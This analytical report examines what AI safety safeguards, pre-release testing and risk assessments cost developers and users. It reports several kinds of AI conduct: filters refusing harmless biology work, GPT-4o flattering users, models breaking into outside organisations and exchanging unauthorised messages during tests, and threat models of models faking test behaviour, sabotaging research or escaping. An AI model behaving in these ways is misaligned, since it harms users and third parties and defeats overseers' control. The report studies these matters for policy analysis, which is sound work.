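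The safeguards most visibly take staff away from other work. According to Mathur, by late November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. It was also moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders, and had postponed training its next model until January. eSecurity Planet reports that the company temporarily redirected about 150 product engineers during an earlier security push. Some people may have been moved more than once, so these numbers can't be added together.

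If 100 such employees are each paid $1 million a year (an invented figure), their pay comes to $100 million a year, but Anthropic would have paid them anyway. It gives up the products and research they would otherwise have worked on, which are much harder to price. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no amounts.

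These costs also can't be assigned to a single test result. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern had prompted the November decision, and the work protects against many dangers at once. Anthropic expects many of its safety goals to require large, company-wide efforts. The link to a finding is clearer at OpenAI, where the possible Critical rating for Astra led directly to stricter requirements, although the Hugging Face incident had already prompted much of the work.

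A developer can avoid some of this engineering by restricting access. OpenAI's framework allows the argument that a model is safe enough because the people who get access won't misuse it, and the company released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. Vetting takes staff time but very little computing power. The main cost is lost revenue from customers who don't qualify. To use invented numbers, if half the customers for a specialised product worth $50 million a year failed the checks, the developer would lose $25 million a year. Restricted access therefore suits a specialised model with few legitimate users much better than a general assistant. It also excludes some legitimate users, such as a small security firm that can't supply the paperwork.

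### Harmless requests that filters block

Safeguards also affect legitimate users by blocking some harmless requests, and the number blocked grows as a developer adds filters. Consider a hypothetical service with five filters, one for each of five risk domains. Each filter wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent. The chance that a harmless request passes all five is 0.998^5, or about 0.990, so together the filters block about 1% of harmless requests. If the service receives 100 million harmless requests a day, that is about 1 million blocked each day.

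The total would be smaller if the filters often made the same mistakes. If all five blocked the same requests, only 200,000 people a day would be wrongly refused, assuming one request each. Better filters would reduce the total more reliably. With five independent filters, each at the 0.05% rate that Anthropic reports for its newer system, it would be about 250,000.

Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests can be a problem for agents. If a filter checks each of the 100 steps in a task and has an independent 0.2% chance of wrongly blocking each one, it will interrupt 18% of harmless tasks. At 0.05%, it will interrupt about 5%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that wrongly blocks one step will probably block others on the same subject. Most tasks would then run uninterrupted, while a few would fail repeatedly.

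Errors also fall mostly on certain users. A filter against biological weapons rarely blocks requests for a recipe or a cover letter, so most of its mistakes affect people who work in biology. As an invented example, suppose the filter wrongly blocks 50,000 of 100 million requests, and biologists make 200,000 of the 100 million. If every mistake fell on biologists, a quarter of their requests would be blocked, although the error rate across the service would be only 0.05%.

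There is some evidence that refusals can be this frequent in specialised work. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of systems that screen biological designs for hazards, measured how often three Claude models refused to engage with a sequence at all:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

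Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences, so a model can be cautious without obstructing nearly as much harmless work as Sonnet 5 did. The refusals may come from the models' training as well as from separate filters. The task was to judge possible hazards, so the rates are probably lower in everyday biology. Even so, a developer that looks only at its average refusal rate could miss a serious loss to people who might use the model for medicine or vaccine research. They may switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and the developer would then lose customers without making anyone safer.

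### What the next domain can reuse

A second domain usually costs less to protect than the first. According to OpenAI's framework, "many safeguards can be reused across different deployments", and the company expects that most deployments may need few new ones. This applies directly to successive releases rather than to added domains. Reused safeguards also still need testing. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that the model resisted techniques found in earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming.

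The framework's requirements overlap across domains. A model rated High needs the same standard of security whether the rating is for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A High rating in either of the first two also requires safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment when its own staff use the model on a large scale. A developer that already meets the requirements for a High rating in biology would therefore need to add little or nothing for self-improvement, but would need to add more for cybersecurity.

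Some parts of each safeguard carry over better than others:

| Safeguard | What a new domain can share | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Almost everything | Nothing, unless the domain needs a higher standard |
| Account monitoring | Usage records, investigators, procedures for suspending accounts | Descriptions of suspicious behaviour in the domain |
| Restricted access | Identity checks and contracts | Rules on who has a legitimate need |
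| Output classifier | Software and often computing power | Rules, training examples and tests |
| Agent monitoring | Alerts and on-call staff | Descriptions of the harmful actions to look for |

Output classifiers are the least reusable of these, because someone has to decide in detail what counts as harmful in each domain. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a single model that filters many kinds of harm. It only labels each request safe or unsafe and gives the most likely category, but it relies on detailed rules for every category, along with harmful examples and harmless ones close to the boundary. Anthropic's filters likewise cover all CBRN weapons with one set of rules.

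Combining domains in one filter saves computing power, since the developer doesn't have to run another model on every request. Wrongful refusals may still accumulate, because each new domain brings its own borderline cases. The developer also still has to do the testing. Anthropic's red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours testing the final version of its newer system with questions about CBRN weapons. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, that would cost more than $340,000, and testing a filter for manipulation would require its own questions and specialists.

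For manipulation, monitoring accounts may work better than filtering individual exchanges. A deceptive political message can be identical to one that a legitimate campaign would write, so a filter that checks a single exchange can't distinguish them. Someone who monitors accounts can notice that hundreds of them are producing the same message under different names. OpenAI already investigates influence operations that use its products, although persuasion isn't among the domains in its framework. A developer that already does this would have much of the safeguard in place before it added manipulation to its framework.

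Suppose, using invented figures, that the hypothetical developer spent $30 million on weight security, $10 million on account monitoring and $5 million on a filter when it found that a model was dangerous in biology. Safeguards against manipulation would then require another $5 million for a filter and $1 million to extend the monitoring. Adding manipulation would therefore cost $6 million, bringing the total to $51 million. Removing it from the list later would save very little of that total.

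This reasoning holds only while the new domain needs no higher standard than the old ones. OpenAI now requires its strictest security for all work that involves Astra or its cyber models, because of a possible Critical rating in one domain. Its 2025 framework went further for Critical ratings, calling for a halt to development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. If manipulation were the first domain to reach such a level, the developer would have to upgrade the safeguards that all its domains share, and the $6 million estimate would be far too low.

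## What a delayed release costs, and to whom

Testing for another risk domain can delay a model's release, and the length of the delay depends mostly on whether the tests run one after another or at the same time. A test run after the others adds its full length to the delay, but one run alongside them adds time only if it finishes last. Suppose the hypothetical developer already runs a three-week biology test. A two-week manipulation test started on the same day would add no delay, while a five-week one would add two weeks.

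### From added domains to added days

Developers can't schedule tests that neatly, because a test takes longer when it turns up something odd. This example allows for that by drawing the length of each test independently from an exponential distribution with an average of one week, so most tests finish in less than a week and a few take much longer. A test that has already run for a week has the same expected time left as one that has just started, which makes the expected wait easy to calculate.

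When three tests run in parallel, the first finishes after a third of a week on average, the second half a week later, and the last a week after that. The total is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 1.8 weeks. In general, the expected wait for n tests is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n weeks, which gives 2.7 weeks for eight tests and 3.3 for fifteen. Run in sequence, three, eight and fifteen tests would take an average of 3, 8 and 15 weeks.

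A sixteenth domain would therefore add a week if the tests run one after another, but only about ten hours if they run in parallel. A long delay also becomes more likely as domains are added, since any one test can overrun. With parallel testing, the chance of waiting more than four weeks is 5% for three domains and 24% for fifteen.

A real developer has more than one team of testers but not one for every domain. If it has three teams, and each team starts on the next test as soon as it finishes the last, the expected waits fall in between:

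| Domains | A team for every test | Three teams | One team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 8 | 2.7 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 15 | 3.3 weeks | 5.8 weeks | 15 weeks |

With three teams, every domain after the third adds a third of a week, or a little over two days.

Even separate teams can delay each other. Few specialists can run in-depth tests, and the same analysts and safety committee may have to read all the results. Computing power and access to the model are also limited. Axios reported that outside testers often share a single connection with a usage cap. If two teams each need that connection's full capacity for a week and start on the same day, both will take about two weeks.

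Fixing a problem found by one test can also make another test's results out of date. If the developer retrains the model to fix a cybersecurity problem, the biology results come from a version it won't release, and it may have to run the biology test again.

The stages of development also happen in sequence. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. If three tests run in parallel take 1.8 weeks on average at each of three stages, testing takes 5.5 weeks in all. A developer can do much of this testing while other work on the model continues, but the last tests need a nearly finished version.

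### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023, but was giving testers only days with its new model o3 (summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). People involved in the work said that testing had become less thorough and had too few resources, and sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

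OpenAI attributed the difference to automation. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a plausible explanation for question sets, which a computer can run and grade in hours. It is less convincing for the work that most concerned the Financial Times, in which experts retrain a model on specialised biological data to see how dangerous it could become. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for such retraining, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

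The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access periods that developers and outside testers had disclosed. An AI model compiled the list and the author spot-checked it, so it may contain errors, though most entries quote a system card or a tester's report. Some of the periods are:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
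|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (sources differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
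| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These periods haven't shrunk steadily. METR had less than a week with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. It also had considerably longer with o3 than the "days" the Financial Times reported, so testers of the same model may have had very different amounts of time. Still, the most recent periods are short, and in July 2026 some testers told Axios they were getting days where they used to get weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most severe risks. Of the models in the table released since 2025, only GPT-5 comes close, because METR first received a version of it four weeks before launch.

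Automation can't explain why a developer hands its model to testers so late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It concluded that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time and declined to give a formal assessment.

When the release date is fixed, adding a domain leaves less time for the others. A team with five working days can spend a day and a quarter on each of four domains, but only one day on each of five. The developer then knows less about each danger, which makes both false alarms and missed dangers more likely. Following the EU's guideline would take four weeks if separate teams assessed the five domains in parallel, but 20 weeks if one team assessed them in turn.

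### Delays at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers rarely announce delays, and nobody outside would notice if an extra test took three days. The best-documented delays are therefore large or newsworthy. None of them clearly resulted from a developer adding a new domain to the list of risks it assesses.

The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest case to an ordinary extra test. In February 2025, shortly before the model's release, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that people might be able to use it to make biological weapons. According to Infobae, which relays a Bloomberg report, he told them to take the time they needed, although competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of testing, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and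 Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful". Anthropic's safety framework already covered biological weapons, so the testing made the company's assessment more thorough but did not extend it to new risks. The tests found no danger above the threshold, so the delay resulted from a false alarm, although nobody could have known that without running them.

The tests did find a danger in GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity, then paused some work on it and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test its cyber abilities before release. OpenAI later confirmed the Critical rating and began releasing the model in early September.

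The release came about four weeks after the warning, but the delay may have been shorter because some of that time would have passed anyway. Cybersecurity had been in OpenAI's framework for years, so the delay came from a worrying result and the security work around it rather than from assessing a wider range of risks.

OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a list of the year's safety incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. Seven weeks later, OpenAI was still citing the model as an example of one it was holding back.

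Assessing a wider range of risks may have contributed to the delay. After July, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which extended its assessment to earlier stages of development. But it has not published results that show whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed under the old rules, and an unauthorised action is a reason to stop a release even if nobody has added a test for it.

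Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, from November 2026 to January, so the delay began before there was a model to test. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also decided to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Postponing pretraining serves mainly to improve security and alignment across the company, so it is more a cost of safeguards than of testing.

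Outsiders can't check how long this delay is. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the purpose was to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. The Tech Trenches post treats the two announcements as describing the same delay, which seems likely because their purposes overlap, though Anthropic gave investors no start date to compare. The post accepts that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

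Anthropic's customers noticed little of this, because the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of two other models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. The postponed training run would have produced a model for later release, so most of the commercial cost of postponing it is also still to come.

### The revenue a new model adds

A delayed release costs a company only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in, because customers go on using the existing models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. That is about $1.3 billion a week, or $7.8 billion over six weeks. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10% (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost about $780 million.

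The same calculation gives a much smaller loss for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Infobae reports that in April 2025 Anthropic was projecting revenue of $2 billion a year, or $38 million a week. A model that added 10% to revenue would have brought in less than $4 million during the week of extra testing. On the same assumption, a week's delay would have cost more than 30 times as much by the third quarter of 2026. Amodei may have found the earlier delay painful more because of competitors and investors than because of lost sales.

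Some of the lost revenue may come back later. For example, a firm that plans to have a new model rewrite its old software can wait a few weeks and then pay for the same work. Other spending goes to competitors permanently. Anthropic's customers can leave quickly, since about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay based on how much they use Claude, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

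The median stay in the lead is about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index. Suppose the invented 10% lasts only while the model leads, and rivals keep to their release dates. The model would then earn about $900 million in extra revenue over its seven weeks. A one-week delay would cost a seventh of that, and a seven-week delay would cost all of it. If rivals had to wait as well, each company could still have its seven weeks, only later.

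This probably overstates the loss, because customers don't all leave when another model takes first place. Thezvi judged that Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's in practical use in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% over the previous quarter. That growth rate and the first-half total of $16.3 billion imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of nearly 150%. If revenue had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about $28 billion in the third quarter, almost $12 billion more than it did.

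That gap is a very loose upper limit on the cost of falling behind for three months. No company can more than double its revenue every quarter for long, and some observers think the slowdown was seasonal. The quarter also doesn't measure the cost of a safety delay, since thezvi attributes the weak period to customers' dislike of several Claude models, rules on data retention and the strength of Astra. The quarter does suggest that a company that temporarily loses the lead grows more slowly but doesn't shrink.

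A lost sale costs Anthropic more than it would cost a company that could cut its spending to match. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of about $269 billion for computing, and it has to pay most of that whether or not it uses the capacity. When customers use Claude less, Anthropic therefore saves little, and its profit falls by most of the lost revenue. It can recover some of the value by giving the idle chips to its researchers.

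Companies may care more about their lead than about a few weeks of sales. WPXI reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. He has also written that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

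Investors didn't seem alarmed by the November announcement. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though this is weak evidence about the cost of the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it. Investors may also have already priced in the delay, since the prospectus had mentioned a delay five weeks earlier.

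### What users lose

When a release is delayed, users lose the value they would have gotten from the new model, minus what they would have paid for it. If, for example, a company would have paid $100 for work worth $250 to it, the developer loses up to $100 in revenue. The company loses $150 in value unless it can get the work done elsewhere.

How this loss is split between the developer and its customers depends on competition. When a rival sells a model that is almost as good, customers switch and lose little, but the developer loses the sale. When no rival model comes close, customers have to use an older model, and the developer may still make the sale later. Users therefore lose more when the leading company delays a release, while a mid-ranked company bears more of the loss from its own delay.

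A delayed release affects some people who never use the model. Amodei expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and science, and a patient whose treatment arrives late loses more than the laboratory that would have paid for the model. Delaying one model by a few weeks probably delays such a treatment by much less, because researchers can use the older model in the meantime and clinical trials take years regardless. The loss is more direct in cybersecurity, where people who maintain software could use a strong model to find and repair flaws. During each week of delay, someone else may find those flaws first.

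A developer can reduce these losses by giving a limited group of outside partners access to the model during the wait, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. This suits cyber defence, where a few organisations maintain software that millions of people use. It helps small firms and ordinary users less, because they are unlikely to be among the partners.

### Delaying public release but not internal use

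AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that delaying only the public release can also make people less safe. During the delay, the developer's staff keep using the new model, including to build the next one, so a longer delay puts the company's own AI further ahead of anything the public has seen. The author recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

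The argument starts with how an AI might take over from humans, or help a small group of people do so. A company uses one model to automate its research, and that model helps build a stronger successor. If the first model has goals its developers never intended, it can pass them on. By the time the successor is ready for release, the company is unlikely to stop it. The successor may be able to fake good behaviour in tests, or it may be so useful that competition makes holding it back very hard. If it can escape or someone steals its weights, the company's decision about release no longer matters. A safety check just before public release would therefore come too late.

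During the delay, the public and most of the government would judge AI by older models. They would have less time to react when the stronger model arrived, and outside researchers could not study it until then. AI Futures Notes argues that releasing the model to selected partners probably would not solve this, because it would do little to make society aware of what the model can do.

Claude Mythos is the blog's main example. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The author thinks the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe and that it would have been better to release it soon after training. Such a delay matters more as development speeds up. METR estimated in November, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as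 a year earlier. At that pace, a four-month delay creates roughly twice as large a gap in ability as it would have a year before.

The case for delay is stronger when the danger is misuse. Criminals can't use a model that only the developer's staff can reach, and defenders with early access can prepare before criminals get it. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years, the author finds the effect unclear, because early releases also teach people what the models can do and let more defenders prepare. Early release may also speed up the whole field, since rivals can use a public model for their own AI research or train on its output. The author thinks this drawback may be larger than misuse, but tentatively guesses that the benefits of early release still outweigh it.

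Critics of waiting until just before release to test models want the delay to begin earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the buyer. An AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company, as happened in the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm".

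Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes less visible dangers. A malicious employee could misuse the unprotected model versions that researchers use for testing. A model that helps write research code could also sabotage the work by falsifying some numbers or misdirecting the researchers.

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to this earlier stage, but Tech Trenches notes that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. The wait also does little to narrow the gap between internal and public models. If the wait had begun for Mythos on 24 February, Anthropic's researchers could have started using the model to improve the next one on 10 March, about three months before the public release.

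An internal wait may delay a developer's work less than it seems to, because its researchers still have the previous model. If the new one would have made their work 10% faster (another invented figure), 14 days without it would set them back by less than a day and a half. The setback would grow steeply if new models began to do most of the research, which is also when the wait would matter most. Waiting also has a safety downside, because a developer learns about a model's alignment by letting its staff use it. AI Futures Notes would prefer developers to gather that experience in settings where less is at stake than in AI research. The author would even have companies release models that can automate nearly all AI research to the public before using them for that research.

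Whether it helps to delay internal use of a model as well as its public release depends on the risk domain. The hypothetical developer's employees are unlikely to use the model at work to manipulate an election, so if the manipulation test is late, the company can let them keep using the model and delay only the public release. If a test for sabotage or for the automation of AI research is late, the company has reason to withhold the model from its own researchers too.

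## What it costs to leave a risk out

The benefit of assessing another risk is the harm it prevents. To measure it, a developer would have to compare what happened with the test to what would have happened without it, but it can observe only one of the two. Suppose the hypothetical developer tests a model for manipulation, finds that the model exceeds the threshold and adds a filter, and the next election passes without incident. The filter may have stopped a manipulation campaign, or nobody may have been planning one. The developer has a record of what it spent on the test and the filter, but not of any harm they prevented.

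The company could count the requests that its filter blocks, but even ten thousand blocked requests could mean a large benefit or none. Some come from curious users or legitimate campaign workers, and a determined manipulator may get the same text from another company's model.

Harm from a risk that a developer left out is easier to see. In the cases below, OpenAI left out a kind of behaviour, X left out a product, and several developers left out a stage of development.

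### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of its model GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to the company's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

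The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its safety tests concentrated on harm done by malicious users, but here the user was the person at risk. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework earlier that month, though a test of whether a model can help someone sway other people would probably have missed sycophancy too. Yet OpenAI staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers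 were studying emotional reliance on the model, though that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

Some expert testers said the updated model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead with the release, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In its review, the company did not estimate how many of them had talked to the updated model or say whether anyone had come to harm, so the extent of the harm to users is unknown. It was probably greatest for people who wanted personal advice, which OpenAI says was a much less common use a year earlier. The company lost a few days of engineering work and had to publicly withdraw the updated model.

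A test would very likely have caught the change. A tester can ask each question twice, stating opposite opinions, and count how often the model agrees with both. Comparing the score with the previous version's avoids the need for an absolute threshold. Such a test should cost less to write than the Virology Capabilities Test, which METR priced at $0.4 million, because it needs no virologists. Even at $0.4 million, it would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per weekly user.

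It is less certain that a bad score would have stopped the release. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress and seldom to block a launch. Its managers might have let users' approval outweigh a poor sycophancy score, as it outweighed the testers' misgivings. OpenAI's decision to add sycophancy tests may therefore matter less than its promise, in the same review, to let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. In October 2025 the company said its standard safety tests for future releases would also cover emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the model.

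### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs they gave it. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the flood of images to 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Musk controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI. X didn't restrict the feature until 8 January.

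IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* gives two counts of sexualised images. One is 1.8 million. The other, an estimate by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, is about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 images of children, which works out to about one every 41 seconds.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three annual reports without mentioning or assessing Grok, although the chatbot was integrated into the network. The Act also requires a separate assessment before a platform adds functions with a critical impact on its risks, and the European Commission is investigating whether X met that duty (Nairametrics, *EU launches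 new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). British law similarly requires an updated assessment before any significant change to a service (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). The law therefore already covered the kind of harm that Grok's deepfakes caused.

The people in the pictures, many of them women and children, suffered most of the harm. By early December 2026, the companies had faced investigations and orders to improve, and the three main cases were at different stages.

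The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*). IAPP reports that the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, says he lacks the powers to enforce the law effectively. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI accepted some of his recommendations but that he considered the violation ongoing.

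Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case on 12 January and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, leaving only X under investigation. In October, after X had fixed a separate flaw in the age checks for pornography, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It was still gathering evidence then and had not issued a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

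The European Commission's investigation, which began on 26 January, was also still pending. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches. The EU has meanwhile changed its AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has prohibited AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The scandal has also created work for companies unconnected to Grok. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect their users from such tools.

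A tester could have found the problem in minutes, without producing any illegal image, by using one photograph of a consenting adult and a one-line request. But the test would have been of little use to a company that was willing to release the feature anyway. Vergnolle argues that the companies removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A formal assessment might still have helped, because X would have had to put its judgement in writing before the launch, and a regulator could then have challenged it.

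### Break-ins during testing in the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. KTVU lists the cases. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported one break-in. Google disclosed only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

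Developers had built their risk assessments mainly around whether a model was safe to release, and had paid less attention to the danger of testing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had not applied the safeguards on its public products to all its internal evaluations. Testers often weaken a model's safeguards on purpose, but OpenAI later found that the tested model's tendency to attack the systems around it could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An assessment of the public product could therefore have been reassuring even though the model was much more dangerous in the test.

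The outside organisations seem to have suffered limited damage. At Hugging Face, the models obtained some private data and credentials, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the break-ins reported by the four developers have had no significant consequences so far. There is no public figure for how much the victims spent on investigation and repairs.

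The consequences for OpenAI were larger. Security work slowed its research, and the company also investigated with outside help, quarantined the model mainly responsible, moved staff to security and alignment, and paused some training.

OpenAI believes that monitoring would have caught the problem. It already had programs that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour.

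Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team noticed a model gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp how significant this was, and they let the evaluations resume. The account of May and June comes largely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July.

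Besides the monitoring and isolation it now requires, OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It has also built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

### Tests that create their own risk

A test can be dangerous when it gives a capable model tools, a hard goal and little supervision. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their unauthorised messages to one another. The models that caused most of the trouble were also using an unusually large amount of reasoning, so they kept going and tried riskier approaches. Testers had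 chosen hard tasks to find the limits of the models' ability, but this also made the test more hazardous.

The risk also grows with the number of runs. Anthropic's review found one organisation breached for every 47,000 runs. At that rate, the hypothetical developer should expect about two break-ins a year if it made 100,000 runs annually. Its real rate could be very different, because many tests give a model no route to the internet, and one setup mistake can cause several break-ins. Still, every new domain that uses agents adds runs, so a developer that widens its testing without improving containment should expect more incidents.

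Testing in some domains adds almost no exposure. A model that answers multiple-choice questions about viruses has no tools to misuse. A manipulation test would add an intermediate amount of exposure, and it could harm people rather than computer systems. If an agent posted messages on a real social network during the test, it could mislead real voters. The developer would need a closed imitation of a social network and paid participants, and would have to tell the participants afterwards which claims they had read were false.

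The cost of the test should include this containment. Suppose the containment costs $1 million to build and $200,000 a year to run and monitor (invented figures). The first-year cost of the manipulation test would then rise from $1.75 million to $2.95 million, or to $2.05 million if three other domains could use the same environment and split the bill equally with it. A developer therefore pays most of the containment expense with its first agent test, as with other shared safeguards.

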